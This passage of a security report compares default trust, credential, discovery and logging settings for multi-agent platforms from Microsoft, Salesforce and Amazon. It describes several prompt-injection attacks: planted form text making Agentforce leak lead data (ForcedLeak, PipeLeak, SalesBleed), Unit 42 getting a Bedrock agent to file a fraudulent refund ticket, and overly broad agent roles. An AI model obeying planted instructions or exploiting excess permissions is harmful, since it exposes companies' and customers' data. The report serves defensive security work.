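Other logs also have limits. Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, records when people use Copilot Studio agents, but Microsoft says it excludes some channels. According to Microsoft's troubleshooting advice, a maker testing an agent can download a snapshot of the conversation that shows handoffs to connected agents. This helps the maker who made the connection, but that person already knows about it. Administrators can also export activity from a whole environment to Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service. This feature was in preview in September 2026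 and works only for Managed Environments, which have extra governance features, according to a set-up walkthrough by Pentyala (2026). An administrator has to create the export, so it isn't on by default.

Since May 2026 administrators have also had an inventory of every Copilot Studio agent in the organisation, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*. Microsoft describes it as a way to discover and audit agents but doesn't mention connections between them. None of these changes concerns the activity tab of the called agent, where Zenity Labs found nothing. A support agent's owner is the person most likely to notice that it has sent a strange email, but still seems to need an administrator to find out why.

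### Whose credentials the tool uses

The harm in Zenity's demonstration arose because the email tool used the maker's credentials, which let the departing employee send email from the maker's mailbox. Had the tool used end-user credentials, the employee could still have connected to the support agent and told it to send email, but the messages would have come from the employee's own mailbox, which the employee could use without a second agent. The same holds for any other tool. Microsoft acknowledges that maker credentials can let users retrieve data or take actions that only the maker's account permits.

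End-user credentials protect against a caller with few rights, but not against a caller with many rights that has been fooled, as AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow showed. Maker credentials give every caller the maker's rights, including any that are fooled or malicious. They are the worse choice for an agent that other people's agents can call, because the owner doesn't know who the callers will be.

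Published accounts disagree about which credentials Copilot Studio selects by default. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio*, an undated analysis by a company that sells access-control software, claims that the product "often selects" maker credentials as the default for tools. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the company, made a stronger claim in a TechNadu interview, *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, saying that Copilot Studio "defaults to the creator's own credentials" for a tool's connection. He argued that an agent therefore typically has the maker's access, which is often far greater than its users have.

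Microsoft's documentation contradicts this for the main types of tool. Connectors, which link an agent to other services, and automated flows use end-user credentials by default, according to Microsoft's page on the security scan. Two makers' experiences support Microsoft's account. In November 2025 a maker who blogs at It Ain't Boring found a tool set to end-user credentials that kept asking for a connection, however often he supplied one. He switched it to his own credentials and "it just worked". Duffy (2026) wrote on a Microsoft support forum that he wanted colleagues to get ServiceNow data through an agent using his read-only access, and had to select maker credentials by hand.

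The documentation should settle what the default is for connectors and flows. BeyondTrust's "often" may still be right for some tools, because Microsoft's February 2026 security post mentions certain tools that start with the maker's credentials. Maxwell-Stewart's general statement is wrong about the default, but it could easily be right about what agents end up using, since both makers moved away from the safe setting to get their agents working.

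Some channels practically require the switch. According to an undated Microsoft page, tools can ask users to sign in on a custom website, in Teams, in SharePoint and in Microsoft's live chat for customer service, but not in mobile apps, on the demonstration website or in channels that run through Azure Bot Service. Where users can't sign in this way, a tool that needs an account has to use one the maker supplies. Microsoft recommends using the maker's account only for low-risk jobs, such as fetching a weather forecast or the support team's phone number. Sending email as the company is obviously not low-risk, but a customer-support agent can hardly send its replies from the customer's mailbox.

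### The control that blocks maker credentials

Administrators can now take the choice away from makers, using a control that took a year to arrive. In summer 2025 Microsoft announced a preview for early August, according to a copy of the notice kept by the IT company itelio. Microsoft then promised general availability for 19 September 2025, but a later notice, also copied by itelio, moved this to 30 October. Microsoft's roadmap still listed the control as in development in July 2026. The final notice gave a date of 25 August 2026. According to itelio's copy, the control is off by default and "no action is required".

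A company that followed the notice to the letter therefore still lets makers use their own credentials.

Microsoft probably ships the control switched off mainly because it takes effect so abruptly. Once an administrator turns it on, every tool of every existing agent in the environment, including automated flows, requires the user's own sign-in and can no longer use stored secrets such as API keys. Users get sign-in prompts in their next conversation. If Microsoft had turned the control on for all customers on 25 August, every scheduled agent that relied on its maker's credentials would have stopped working that day.

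That is a good reason to leave existing environments alone, but a weaker one for new environments, which have no agents to break. ServiceNow made this distinction in its default for agents without access lists, but Microsoft doesn't make it in its notice. The control also can't exempt a single agent, so a company with one important overnight job has to either move that job to another environment or leave maker credentials available to everyone who builds in the same one.

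A third kind of identity may make this easier. Microsoft reports that since July 2026 Copilot Studio has automatically given each new agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for accounts and sign-in. In November Microsoft announced that supported agents can also have their own Microsoft 365 accounts. An overnight agent with its own account would not need to use its maker's, and an administrator could limit that account to the one mailbox or database the job requires. Anyone able to call the agent could still use the account's rights, but those rights would be narrower than a person's if someone had limited them.

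### Collections in the Entra registry

Connected Agents works within one environment at a time. For the whole organisation, Microsoft built something closer to ServiceNow's search, but later withdrew the pages for managing it.

The Entra Agent Registry was a catalogue that agents could query for other agents. Administrators sorted its entries into collections, and a query returned only those agents that the collections allowed the caller to find. Microsoft's undated documentation describes three kinds:

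- The Global collection makes its members discoverable across the whole organisation. They inherit a policy named "Discoverable by All".
- Custom collections have boundaries that an administrator sets. In Microsoft's example, agents in a human-resources collection can find and work with one another only.
- The Quarantined collection is for agents whose discovery an administrator wants to restrict. Its members can't discover other agents or users.

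"Discoverable by All" was the default only for agents in the Global collection, and during the preview administrators had to move agents into collections by hand. Since a query returned agents based on their collection membership, an agent outside every collection should have stayed out of the results. Agents in the registry therefore seem to have been hidden by default and discoverable by all once an administrator added them to Global. The preview also limited each collection to 100 agents, so a large company could not have made all its agents discoverable this way.

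"All" also had a limit on which agents could search. Only an agent with an Entra identity and a suitable registry role could query the registry, although agents without an identity could belong to a collection and appear in results. When few agents had identities, this rule kept the number that could search small. Copilot Studio now creates an identity for every new agent, so the identity requirement will no longer exclude many agents if Microsoft has kept it in whatever replaces the registry.

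An agent that found another agent still needed permission to use it, which Entra controlled through separate access policies. Microsoft compared ordinary access groups to a rule on who may enter a room, and collections to a rule on who can be seen and spoken to. The separation is sound because a mistake in one setting would not by itself expose an agent. A company could hide its payroll agent from most other agents and still require permission from the few that found it. Copilot Studio has no comparable pair of settings for connected agents, so sharing and a single switch control both discovery and use.

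On 1 May 2026 Microsoft retired the registry and collections pages in the Entra admin center. Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026), a notice dated 9 April, names Agent 365 as the "single source of truth" for finding and managing agents. Administrators can still see a list of agents in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Microsoft will also retire the old registry's API, and customers will have to register the agents in that registry again through a new API.

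The notice doesn't name a replacement for collections, but it says that agent functionality, access and governance capabilities don't change. That could mean existing collections still apply. If so, administrators have lost the page where they could check or correct them. A company that quarantined an agent in March would have good reason to ask Microsoft whether the agent was still quarantined in May.

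### What Agent 365 governs by default

Agent 365's organisation-wide settings mostly control how people use agents. Microsoft's *Configure Agent 365 Access and Sharing Policies* calls them the "outermost governance layer" and lists three: allowed agent types, sharing, and user access. Microsoft's undated page on the settings explains each one.

The "Allowed agent types" setting determines whether employees can install agents made by Microsoft, by their own organisation or by outside publishers. If an administrator disallows outside publishers, their agents disappear from the store that employees see. The setting doesn't affect whether two agents already in use can find each other. Microsoft doesn't state the setting's default on that page. Topedia's *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default* (2026) reports that from October 2026 the setting also covers federated connectors,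 which link Microsoft 365 Copilot to outside services. These connectors, including any that Microsoft adds later, are on by default for everyone with a Copilot licence.

By default, the "User access" setting lets all users reach agents, subject to the company's other app policies. An administrator can limit access to certain groups or block it for everyone.

The sharing setting covers only agents built with Agent Builder, a different tool within Microsoft 365 Copilot, so setting it to "No users" doesn't stop makers from connecting to one another's Copilot Studio agents. Even for Agent Builder agents, "No users" is the strictest value but still lets people share an agent directly with named colleagues. In Copilot Studio, where sharing decides who may connect, sharing has its own limits. Microsoft's February 2026 post recommends using them to keep agents from being shared too widely.

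Microsoft 365 Copilot has its own version of connected agents, with tighter defaults than Copilot Studio's. Microsoft (2025) announced in November that Researcher, Copilot's agent for longer research tasks, would be the first to use it. Researcher might get sales or inventory figures from another company's agent while writing a report. Each agent can have up to ten connected agents. The user must have acquired both the main agent and the connected one, and can turn off an acquired agent for a single conversation.

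According to HubSite 365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a summary of a Microsoft demonstration, the developer lists the permitted helpers in the agent's configuration file. The agents exchange only text, and the user has to confirm before a connected agent calls an outside service. An injection that reached Researcher could therefore make it call only agents that a developer had listed and the user had installed, and the user could refuse any call to an outside service. Users who approve such calls out of habit would lose much of that protection.

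Administrators can decide which agents are available in the company, so they can remove a helper completely. But they can change an agent's list of helpers only "if allowed by the developer". An administrator who wanted to keep an agent and its helper but cut the link between them might have to ask the company that made one of them.

The limits on discovery that clearly remain are therefore local. A Copilot Studio maker chooses from agents in the same environment, and a Microsoft 365 agent is limited to the agents its developer listed. How much protection an environment gives depends on how a company divides its agents. If a company builds them all in one environment, there is no boundary between them apart from sharing. Maxwell-Stewart told TechNadu that most customers leave their environments unmanaged and seldom require approval to create one. Copilot Studio agents can also reach beyond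 their environment, because since April 2026 they have been able to connect to outside agents through A2A, according to Microsoft's list of changes.

Microsoft may be adding a control that applies across groups of environments. In a July walkthrough of rules for these groups, Pentyala (2026) refers to a Microsoft page titled "Configure channel publishing and connected agent access (preview)". His example covers only channel publishing. He blocks Facebook and WhatsApp for a whole group, which also cuts off agents already published there. To do this, he has to create a group, add a Managed Environment to it, choose the permitted channels and publish the rule. If the setting for connected agents works the same way, it will let an administrator override the open default across many environments at once, but only in a company that has already organised its environments into groups.

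## Salesforce Agentforce: connections that a builder must make

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of their customers, sales leads and support cases. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work on those records. Each company has one or more "orgs", which are separate copies of Salesforce with their own data, users and permissions.

When several Agentforce agents work together, a "Super Agent" talks to the user and delegates tasks to "Connected Subagents". A Connected Subagent is a complete agent that a builder has manually added to the Super Agent. (Salesforce also uses "subagent" alone for a section inside a single agent, formerly called a topic.) Unlike ServiceNow Now Assist, Agentforce doesn't group agents automatically, so publishing an agent doesn't make it available to the others.

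Each connection is a short block in Agent Script, Salesforce's language for defining agents. According to Salesforce's undated developer page *Agent Script Blocks*, the block contains the address of one agent in the same org, which the software fills in when a builder connects the two agents. As in Copilot Studio, planted text might lead an agent to misuse an existing connection but shouldn't be able to create a new one. By default, therefore, agents can't contact each other.

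### How a request finds its agent

Salesforce's *What Is Multi-Agent Orchestration*, which dates from the feature's beta period, gives the example of a Super Agent for employee services with Connected Subagents for HR, IT support and facilities. When an employee writes that she can't log in to her laptop, the Super Agent's router compares her message with each Connected Subagent's description and picks IT support as the best match. The Super Agent passes on her identity and the details of the problem, then waits while the IT agent does its own reasoning and uses its own tools. When the result comes back, the Super Agent takes over again and answers her. If she then asks how many vacation days she has left, the question goes to the HR agent. She sees one conversation throughout, so she might not notice if a request went to the wrong agent.

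Routing depends mainly on the descriptions. According to Salesforce's *How to Set Up a Super Agent with Connected Subagents*, vague or overlapping descriptions are the most common cause of misrouting. The post describes a Super Agent built for a delivery service, with Connected Subagents for logistics, accounts and billing, and reports that descriptions alone got the routing right "about 80% of the time".

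In one of the failures, a customer who had waited too long for a delivery demanded a refund. The model sent the request to billing because it contained the word "refund", although the order was still on its way and logistics should have handled it. The builder added a step that looks up the order's status before the model starts reasoning, and a rule that sends the request to logistics whenever the order is in progress.

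The 80% is one builder's estimate from a build with three agents, and the builder doesn't give the number of test requests, so it's a poor guide to what other companies would get. But in its undated announcement *Scaling Beyond One Agent?*, Salesforce acknowledges that even 95% isn't good enough for an order return or a compliance check. The refund case also matters for security, because one word in a customer's message outweighed the builder's intention without anyone attacking the system. A fixed rule is more reliable because it uses the order's status from the database, which a customer can't change by rephrasing a message. However, the rule covers only the cases the builder thought of.

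### Which limits are security choices

A Super Agent can have up to seven Connected Subagents. Salesforce only recommended this number during the beta, but *How to Choose Your Agentforce Interoperability Architecture*, an undated guide by Anand, Basi and colleagues on the Agentforce product team, lists it as a current limit of Agent Script. The reason seems to be accuracy. *3 Signs You’ve Outgrown a Single Agent*, an undated Salesforce post from after the beta, reports that in internal tests agents most often began to confuse requests once they had more than seven subagents. The limit also caps the number of agents that a hijacked Super Agent could call directly, but Salesforce doesn't give that as a reason.

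The limit on delegation between orgs is more deliberate. An agent in one org can hand a task to an agent in another, but that second agent can't pass it on to a third. In the same guide, Anand and colleagues describe this as "intentional delegation instead of an open network" and explain that it prevents unpredictable chaining. Companies often use separate orgs to keep data apart, and a longer chain would let planted text reach more orgs. This is the clearest security choice among Agentforce's limits, although the stated reason is predictability.

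The limit on chains of agents is less settled within a single org. Salesforce tells builders that Connected Subagents "do not route or orchestrate", and that one trying to call another is a sign of bad architecture. But the product team's guide lists nested delegation among the constraints that determine what builders can ship now and what they should plan for next quarter. Salesforce may therefore allow longer chains later, and a company that relies on short ones should recheck the limit after each release.

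Before an agent from another vendor can receive work over A2A, an administrator has to register it by hand, giving its skills, capabilities and transport protocols, and someone then has to connect it to an Agentforce agent. The product team lists manual registration as a disadvantage, along with the difficulty of trusting third-party agents. Registration does prevent an outside vendor from getting into the system just by publishing an agent card, although it looks more like set-up work than an intended safeguard. Delegation to outside agents was still in pilot when Salesforce announced that orchestration within an org was generally available.

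According to the beta notes, Salesforce also restricts which types of agent can work together. Agentforce has employee agents, for a company's own staff, and service agents, for its customers. An employee Super Agent can have Connected Subagents of either type, but a service Super Agent can have only service agents. Salesforce gives no reason in the notes, though the restriction may follow from how the two types get their permissions. It prevents a member of the public who is chatting with a service agent from getting it to recruit an employee agent. Text that the public writes can still reach an employee agent if the company saves it in a record and an employee asks the agent to read it.

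### Whose consent and whose permissions

*Agent Script Blocks* describes a connection only from the caller's side. The builder chooses the agent, specifies which values to pass to it and can write a description. None of the steps requires the other agent's owner to agree. In *3 Signs*, Salesforce promotes orchestration as a way for legal, finance and marketing departments to build their own agents and connect them when they are ready. The owner will therefore often be involved in practice, but that depends on how colleagues work together, and the software doesn't enforce it. Copilot Studio, by contrast, has a switch that an owner can turn off to refuse connections.

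An employee agent's actions run as the person who wrote the prompt, while a service agent's actions run as the agent itself, according to Salesforce's undated developer page *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*. A builder must therefore give every service agent an account to run under. In Agent Script, a new agent is a service agent unless the builder or a template specifies otherwise.

A service agent's account usually has access to many customers' records, so the code behind each action must determine which records the person in the chat may see. Salesforce requires developers of private actions to verify the customer and restrict the action to that customer's data. For a team of agents, it recommends verifying the customer once, in the Super Agent, and passing the result on. This saves customers from proving who they are several times, but the Connected Subagent then relies on a check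 made elsewhere. If the Super Agent's builder takes the customer number from something the customer typed, the Connected Subagent could look up a stranger's orders without detecting a problem. Salesforce calls it critical that users can't control this value, but the builder of a Connected Subagent may have no say in how another department's Super Agent obtains it.

Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (July 2026), an article by a company that sells monitoring for agents, claims that every Agentforce agent runs under its own account. In its example, a sales rep asks an agent about the top deals and gets data she couldn't have opened herself. The claim contradicts Salesforce's rule for employee agents, and Salesforce's developer page is the better source. But a rep could still get such data. An employee Super Agent may delegate to a service agent, whose actions would run with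 the service agent's permissions. Obsidian Security also points out that custom code and automated flows can run in a "system mode" that ignores what the user may see, which could affect agents of either type.

Outside agents that connect to Salesforce through the Model Context Protocol act as the signed-in user, with all of that user's access. Salesforce warns customers not to rely on an outside agent's own guardrails and tells them to design permissions specifically for the agent. These arrangements may soon change. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) reported on 3 December that Salesforce was introducing separate identities for agents.

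### Confirmation is off unless someone turns it on

A builder must set up an Agentforce agent's connections, but by default the agent can run actions without asking the user first. Builders can require confirmation for an action. Salesforce's *GenAiFunctionDefinition*, a reference page for a release still in preview, gives the default for this setting as "false", as does an older version of the page. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* lists the equivalent property as optional. Salesforce tells developers to turn confirmation on for any custom action that changes data or does something sensitive, such as sending email for the user.

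Salesforce itself requires confirmation for some ready-made actions, rather than leaving the choice to the builder. On 14 August 2025, it announced in its *Security Advisories* that two actions for updating customers' contact details would now require confirmation because of the risk of prompt injection. A second notice, on 25 August, added eight more, including those that cancel orders, create support cases and reset passwords. Salesforce described this as a measure for all its standard actions, but only recommended that customers require confirmation for custom actions.

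With a service agent, the customer in the chat gives the confirmation. As with ServiceNow's approvals, this helps when someone else's text has misled the agent, but not when the customer is the attacker. In that case, the company has to rely on the verification step and the permissions of the agent's account.

Two other Salesforce products have more cautious settings, which don't apply to the agents described so far. One is Agentforce Vibes, which helps developers write code. According to Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*, it has one mode that requires approval for every tool call, one that requires approval for file edits and other changes, and one that never requires approval. Salesforce recommends the second mode. A separate setting that approves certain write operations automatically is off by default. Even when it is on, deployments and deletions need approval unless the developer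 changes that too.

Agentforce Coworker can create and update customer records for employees. Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker* describes a switch that lets an administrator allow such changes for each data source. The user must then confirm each change, and Coworker applies that user's own permissions. A single command can cover up to 15 records, so a hurried user could approve many changes at once. Still, both products separate reading from writing and prompt a person before writing. Agentforce's custom actions could have the same default, though it would interrupt users more often, but Salesforce leaves developers to build it.

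Logging is also partly up to the customer. Agent Script's setting for detailed event logs is off by default. Session tracing separately records the user's input and the agent's decisions, actions and errors. When one agent delegates to another, the trace continues into the second, according to Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* In Copilot Studio, by contrast, Zenity Labs found that the called agent's activity log stayed empty. Tracing is now free for all Agentforce customers, but the set-up steps in Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* tell administrators to turn on any data collection that isn't already running. The export covers one session at a time and only sessions from the previous 72 hours, so a security team that hears about an incident a week later can't use it to retrieve the trace.

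Obsidian Security argues that Salesforce's standard logs have another gap, because they record what an agent did without reliably linking it to the person who asked and what that person was allowed to see. The company sells a product to fill this gap, but MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, raises much the same concern about multi-agent systems in general, where the user's identity can get lost along the chain and the audit trail with it.

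### ForcedLeak

Explicit connections between agents do not protect against attacks that need only one agent, such as ForcedLeak, which Noma Security disclosed in September 2025. Noma rated its severity at 9.4 out of 10. The attack affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns form submissions on a company's website into sales leads in Salesforce. Anyone who could fill in the form could attempt the attack.

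According to The Hacker News, the attacker put instructions in the form's description field, which Salesforce stored with the lead. Later, an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead in the usual way. The agent did so, but it also followed the planted instructions, collected sensitive information about leads from the company's records and sent it out in a request for an image. The request went to a domain that Salesforce's systems already trusted. The domain had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5.

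No setting for connections between agents would have made a difference, because the attacker needed only one agent. That agent read text from strangers, had access to valuable records and could send data out. Requiring explicit connections does little to protect a company whose single agent can already do all three. The employee's request was genuine, and confirmation probably wouldn't have helped either, because looking up leads and displaying an image aren't the kinds of action for which Salesforce recommends it.

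Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and, from 8 September, made its Trusted URL list mandatory for Agentforce. According to PromptArmor, when an agent's answer appears in Salesforce's web application, the software now replaces any address that isn't on the list with a placeholder. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reported that Noma disclosed the problem publicly on 25 September.

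Salesforce enforced its list of trusted URLs by default, so even customers that had never looked at the setting were protected. Customers did have to add any outside addresses their agents needed or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Microsoft's control over maker credentials, by contrast, stays off until an administrator turns it on. ForcedLeak had used an address that was already on Salesforce's trusted list, so enforcing the list without also recovering the expired domain could have left the original route open.

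The list also covers only one way for data to leave. In April 2026 the company Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak, which again started with text in a public lead form. This time the agent sent the records out by email, and Capsule found no cap on how much it would send, according to Claw Times. The same article quotes Salesforce as having "remediated the specific scenario", and the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also records that Salesforce patched the problem. Claw Times reports that confirmation is now on by default for agents' email actions. Salesforce had again changed a default for everyone, having previously only recommended confirmation for sending email.

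A set of weaknesses called SalesBleed followed five months later. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported that they exposed customer records through prompt injection and DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. An attacker can hide stolen data in the domain name that a computer looks up, so the data can leave without an email or a visible link. Salesforce had restricted both by then, but planted text could still make its agents give up customer data.

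## Amazon Bedrock: broad permissions in the starter toolkit, review in the registry

Amazon Bedrock is Amazon's cloud service for using language models and building agents with them. Most people who set up agents there are developers, who write code and permission files instead of picking from a menu as a Copilot Studio maker would. Amazon has no single default for trust between agents. In Bedrock Agents, its older product, developers connect agents one by one, but the main protections against injected text are off until developers turn them on. The starter toolkit for AgentCore, a newer service for running agents, gave each agent permission to call every other agent in the account. AWS Agent Registry, a catalogue, hides an agent from searches until someone approves its record.

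### Supervisors and collaborators

In Bedrock Agents, a developer attaches "collaborator" agents to a "supervisor", the orchestrator. The supervisor's standard instructions list the collaborators it can use. As in Copilot Studio and Agentforce, planted text shouldn't be able to add agents to that list.

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, an April 2026 study by Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes two ways of dividing the work. In Supervisor Mode, the supervisor splits up every request, sends the parts to collaborators and combines their answers. Supervisor with Routing Mode puts a small router in front of the supervisor. The router sends simple requests to a collaborator, which answers the user directly, and passes only complex or ambiguous ones to the supervisor. This is faster, but the supervisor can't refuse a harmful request that the router classifies as simple.

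Bedrock doesn't ask the user to approve an agent's action unless the developer has enabled confirmation for that action, according to AWS's undated help page *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*. When the agent decides to take an action that needs confirmation, Bedrock returns the details of the planned call to the application, and the call goes ahead only if the user confirms it. AWS recommends confirmation as a safeguard against prompt injection, because if data from a tool contains an instruction, the agent "will go ahead and comply". Salesforce's Agentforce also leaves confirmation off by default for custom actions.

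### Unit 42's test of a sample application

Unit 42 tested an energy-management application that AWS publishes for training workshops. It has a supervisor agent and three collaborators, which forecast consumption, advise on solar panels and reduce peak load. The researchers ran it in their own accounts on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompt templates.

Two protections, Guardrails and pre-processing, were left off. Guardrails filter what enters and leaves a model, and one of these filters detects prompt attacks. Pre-processing checks and classifies a user's message before the agents start work on it.

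The attacker in this test was an ordinary user typing into the chatbot, whereas AppOmni's attack used a planted ticket. Unit 42 first worked out which mode the application used and which collaborators it had. The default template instructs the supervisor not to reveal its agents or tools, but the researchers got around this by asking for general descriptions of what the collaborators could do. They then wrote requests that the supervisor or router would pass unchanged to a chosen collaborator.

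In this way they obtained a paraphrase of one collaborator's instructions and a list of another's tools with the inputs each one needs. In the most serious attack, they got the solar panel agent to file a false support ticket that granted the attacker a refund and free credits. The agent is supposed to create tickets only for problems it can't resolve automatically. The tool's log showed the attacker's text word for word. No company lost money, since this was a sample application. In a real one, the loss would depend on whether anyone checked such tickets before paying.

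AWS suggested turning on the Guardrail for prompt attacks, which stopped all of the attacks. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. It reports that Guardrails and pre-processing block the attacks "when properly configured", which implies that a developer has to set them up. A developer who didn't know about them would probably build an application much like Unit 42's.

The Guardrail's success is encouraging, but the researchers designed their attacks for an application without one. An attacker who expected a filter would try to word the request to get past it, and the test didn't measure how often that would work. User confirmation wouldn't have helped, because the attacker was the user. Unit 42 also recommends that tools check their inputs strictly. A ticket tool that rejected refunds without a matching overpayment would have stopped this ticket even if the agent had been fooled.

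These defaults matter less for new projects than they did in April. AWS now calls the product "Agents Classic", has put it in maintenance mode, and offers instructions for moving agents to AgentCore. An AgentCore agent can still pause for outside input through a particular kind of tool. The developer presumably has to add that tool, so approval would again be opt-in.

### What the starter toolkit's roles allowed

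AgentCore's starter toolkit is a command-line program for getting an agent running quickly. A single launch command creates a place for the agent to run, a memory store, a repository for its packaged software and an IAM role.

IAM (Identity and Access Management) is AWS's permission system. An IAM role is an identity that software can take on, and the policies attached to the role list which actions the software may take on which resources. A policy might let an agent read one named memory store. If the policy has a wildcard (an asterisk) instead of the name, the agent may read every memory store that the rest of the line covers. AgentCore runs each agent under an IAM role called its execution role, so the agent uses other AWS services with that role's permissions, not those of the person in the chat.

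According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, the toolkit creates this role whenever a developer doesn't specify an existing one. It derives the role's name from the agent's, so each agent gets a role of its own. That looks like good separation. But Unit 42 found wildcards throughout the policies, which meant that each of these separate roles had much the same reach across the account:

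- **Memory.** An agent could read the stored conversations of every other agent, and could also alter them.
- **Code interpreters.** These run code for agents under roles of their own. An agent with few permissions could use an interpreter with many, and the code would run with the interpreter's permissions.
- **Container images.** An image is the packaged form in which a program runs, usually with its source code and configuration inside. An agent could download any image in the account, including those of software that had nothing to do with agents.
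- **Other agents.** An agent could invoke any other agent, including one with higher privileges.

With these permissions, a code interpreter is another confused deputy.

The permissions were also more dangerous together than separately. To read another agent's memory, an attacker needed only the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess but was never meant as a security control. Unit 42 used one agent's role to download another agent's image and found the identifier in a file inside. With that identifier, an attacker could have copied the second agent's conversation history or planted false entries there.

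Unit 42 calls this "Agent God Mode". The name slightly overstates the access, because the wildcards covered AgentCore and container images, while an administrator's permissions cover the whole account. The attacker also has to compromise one agent first, thoroughly enough to use its role. Planted text that only changes what the agent writes would not be enough. The agent would need a tool that runs code or sends its own requests to AWS, which agents that analyse data or write software often have.

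*AgentCore or AgentSore*, an article by Mitigant, another security company, describes the same role and the same four openings. Both companies sell protection for cloud systems, but any developer who ran the toolkit could check the finding by reading the role's policies.

The toolkit's role gave code inside one agent standing permission to call all the others, whether or not the developer had intended them to work together. Unlike the other platforms' defaults, this one did not require an orchestrator to choose an agent or anyone to make a connection.

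### AWS's response

Unit 42 reported the roles to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS said the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December and sent its clarifications on 28 January 2026. It acknowledged that the automatic roles have "a flat permission structure" that grants more than an agent needs, and said that nobody should use them in production. AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. Unit 42 doesn't mention any change to the roles themselves.

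A warning in the documentation helps only the developers who read it, and the toolkit is designed to reduce how much they need to read. As of June 2026, AWS still advertised automatic roles on the toolkit's page as "Instant Setup" and put its advice to narrow them in a later section on moving to production. The sample role further down the page is narrower than the one Unit 42 examined. It can't read memory or invoke other agents, but it can still download every container image in the account. AWS doesn't say on the page whether the toolkit now creates this narrower role or the old one.

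The same page recommends a newer program, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. Its roles for agents seem narrower. In *add IAM permissions guide and policy files*, a guide submitted to the program's public code in March, Kashinath (2026) states that the CLI gives agents policies "scoped to the specific resource". The roles don't come with a permissions boundary, a second policy that caps what a role can do, so a company that wants one has to add it.

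A different role in the CLI has very broad permissions by default. The CLI deploys through CloudFormation, the AWS service that creates and changes infrastructure, and CloudFormation normally has full administrator access. No agent runs under that role, so an attacker who took over an agent would not gain the role's permissions, but someone who stole a developer's credentials might well be able to use it to deploy something malicious. Kashinath gives instructions for replacing the administrator access with a shorter list of permissions, which the guide describes as common in large organisations.

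The two kinds of role are easy to confuse because AWS's warnings about them are similar. In April 2026, AWS warned that policies created by the CLI were "designed for development and testing purposes", almost the same words it had used about the toolkit. The CLI policies were for the developer who deploys an agent. They were also broad, but leaving them in place did not give any agent the right to call another.

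By December, the sample execution role in AWS's general documentation also contained no permission to invoke other agents or read their memories. Like the toolkit's sample, it still covered all of the account's container images. It also lets an agent obtain an access token for a user by supplying that user's identifier, without proof from the company's sign-in system that the user is present. Anyone who copies the sample role unchanged grants this permission, although AWS tells customers whose applications can supply such proof to deny it explicitly in production.

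Companies that started with the old toolkit may keep its roles even after they switch to the AgentCore CLI. AWS's *Migrating from the Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit to the AgentCore CLI* promises a move without downtime or re-creating resources. To make that possible, AWS adopted a change on 30 March that made the CLI reuse an agent's existing role if the old project specifies one (jesseturner21, 2026, *extract and pass through executionRoleArn from starter toolkit YAML*). Reusing the role is sensible, since a new, narrower one could break an agent that people depend on. ServiceNow made the same choice for upgraded instances. But a team could reasonably believe that moving to the recommended CLI had dealt with Unit 42's findings, when its oldest agents still had every permission the toolkit gave them.

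### Review before an agent becomes discoverable

AWS (2026) announced a preview of Agent Registry on 9 April. On 31 August, AWS (2026) announced its general availability and introduced automatic detection of agents across an organisation. The registry holds records of agents, tools and other resources, and both people and agents can search it.

A registry record describes what an agent does and how to reach it. AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, written for the preview, describes two roles, a publisher who writes and submits the record and a curator who approves or rejects it. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that records start as drafts and become discoverable only after approval. The search matches meaning as well as words, so a query for "payment processing" can find a record its publisher labelled "billing". Publishers therefore can't keep an agent out of unwelcome searches by giving it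 a dull description, so keeping it out depends on the approval step.

By default, records submitted to the registry need manual review, according to AWS's reference for setting up registries. Administrators can configure an automatic rule instead, but the only one available is `APPROVE_ALL`. The registry's settings can't automatically approve harmless agents while holding back those that handle payments, so a company that wants this would have to write the logic itself. According to HKU SPACE's *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, a repost of AWS's launch article, the registry sends out an event when a record is waiting, and a company's own software can then scan the record and report a decision. A busy team without such software may be tempted to use `APPROVE_ALL`.

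AWS assures people who search the registry that everything they find has been reviewed. This isn't true of registries that use `APPROVE_ALL`, and searchers may have no way of knowing whether the one they are searching does.

Automatic detection makes the choice of rule more important. It's off by default, and turning it on requires steps in both the organisation's main account and the account that will own the registry. Once it's on, AWS creates a record for every AgentCore agent in all of the organisation's accounts, including agents that already exist. The teams that own the agents don't have to do anything, and the procedure doesn't require their agreement. These records need approval like any others, but if an administrator combines detection with `APPROVE_ALL`, every team's AgentCore agents become discoverable across the organisation. That is close to ServiceNow's default, except that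 on AWS someone has to choose both settings.

Detected records also give a curator little information. The registry names each one after its account, region and resource instead of using the name the agent's developers chose. People can add a description, and a careful curator would require one.

Approval covers an agent's record, not its behaviour. If a detected agent's protocol, sign-in method or address changes, the registry creates a new draft for review, and people searching the registry still see the approved version during the review. A refresh that finds no change in these details leaves the record as it is, and a new version of the agent doesn't update the record's version number. So a team could give an approved agent a tool for issuing refunds, deploy it at the same address and keep the approval. A company that wants a second review in such cases has to build it into its own release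 process.

### Being listed and being callable

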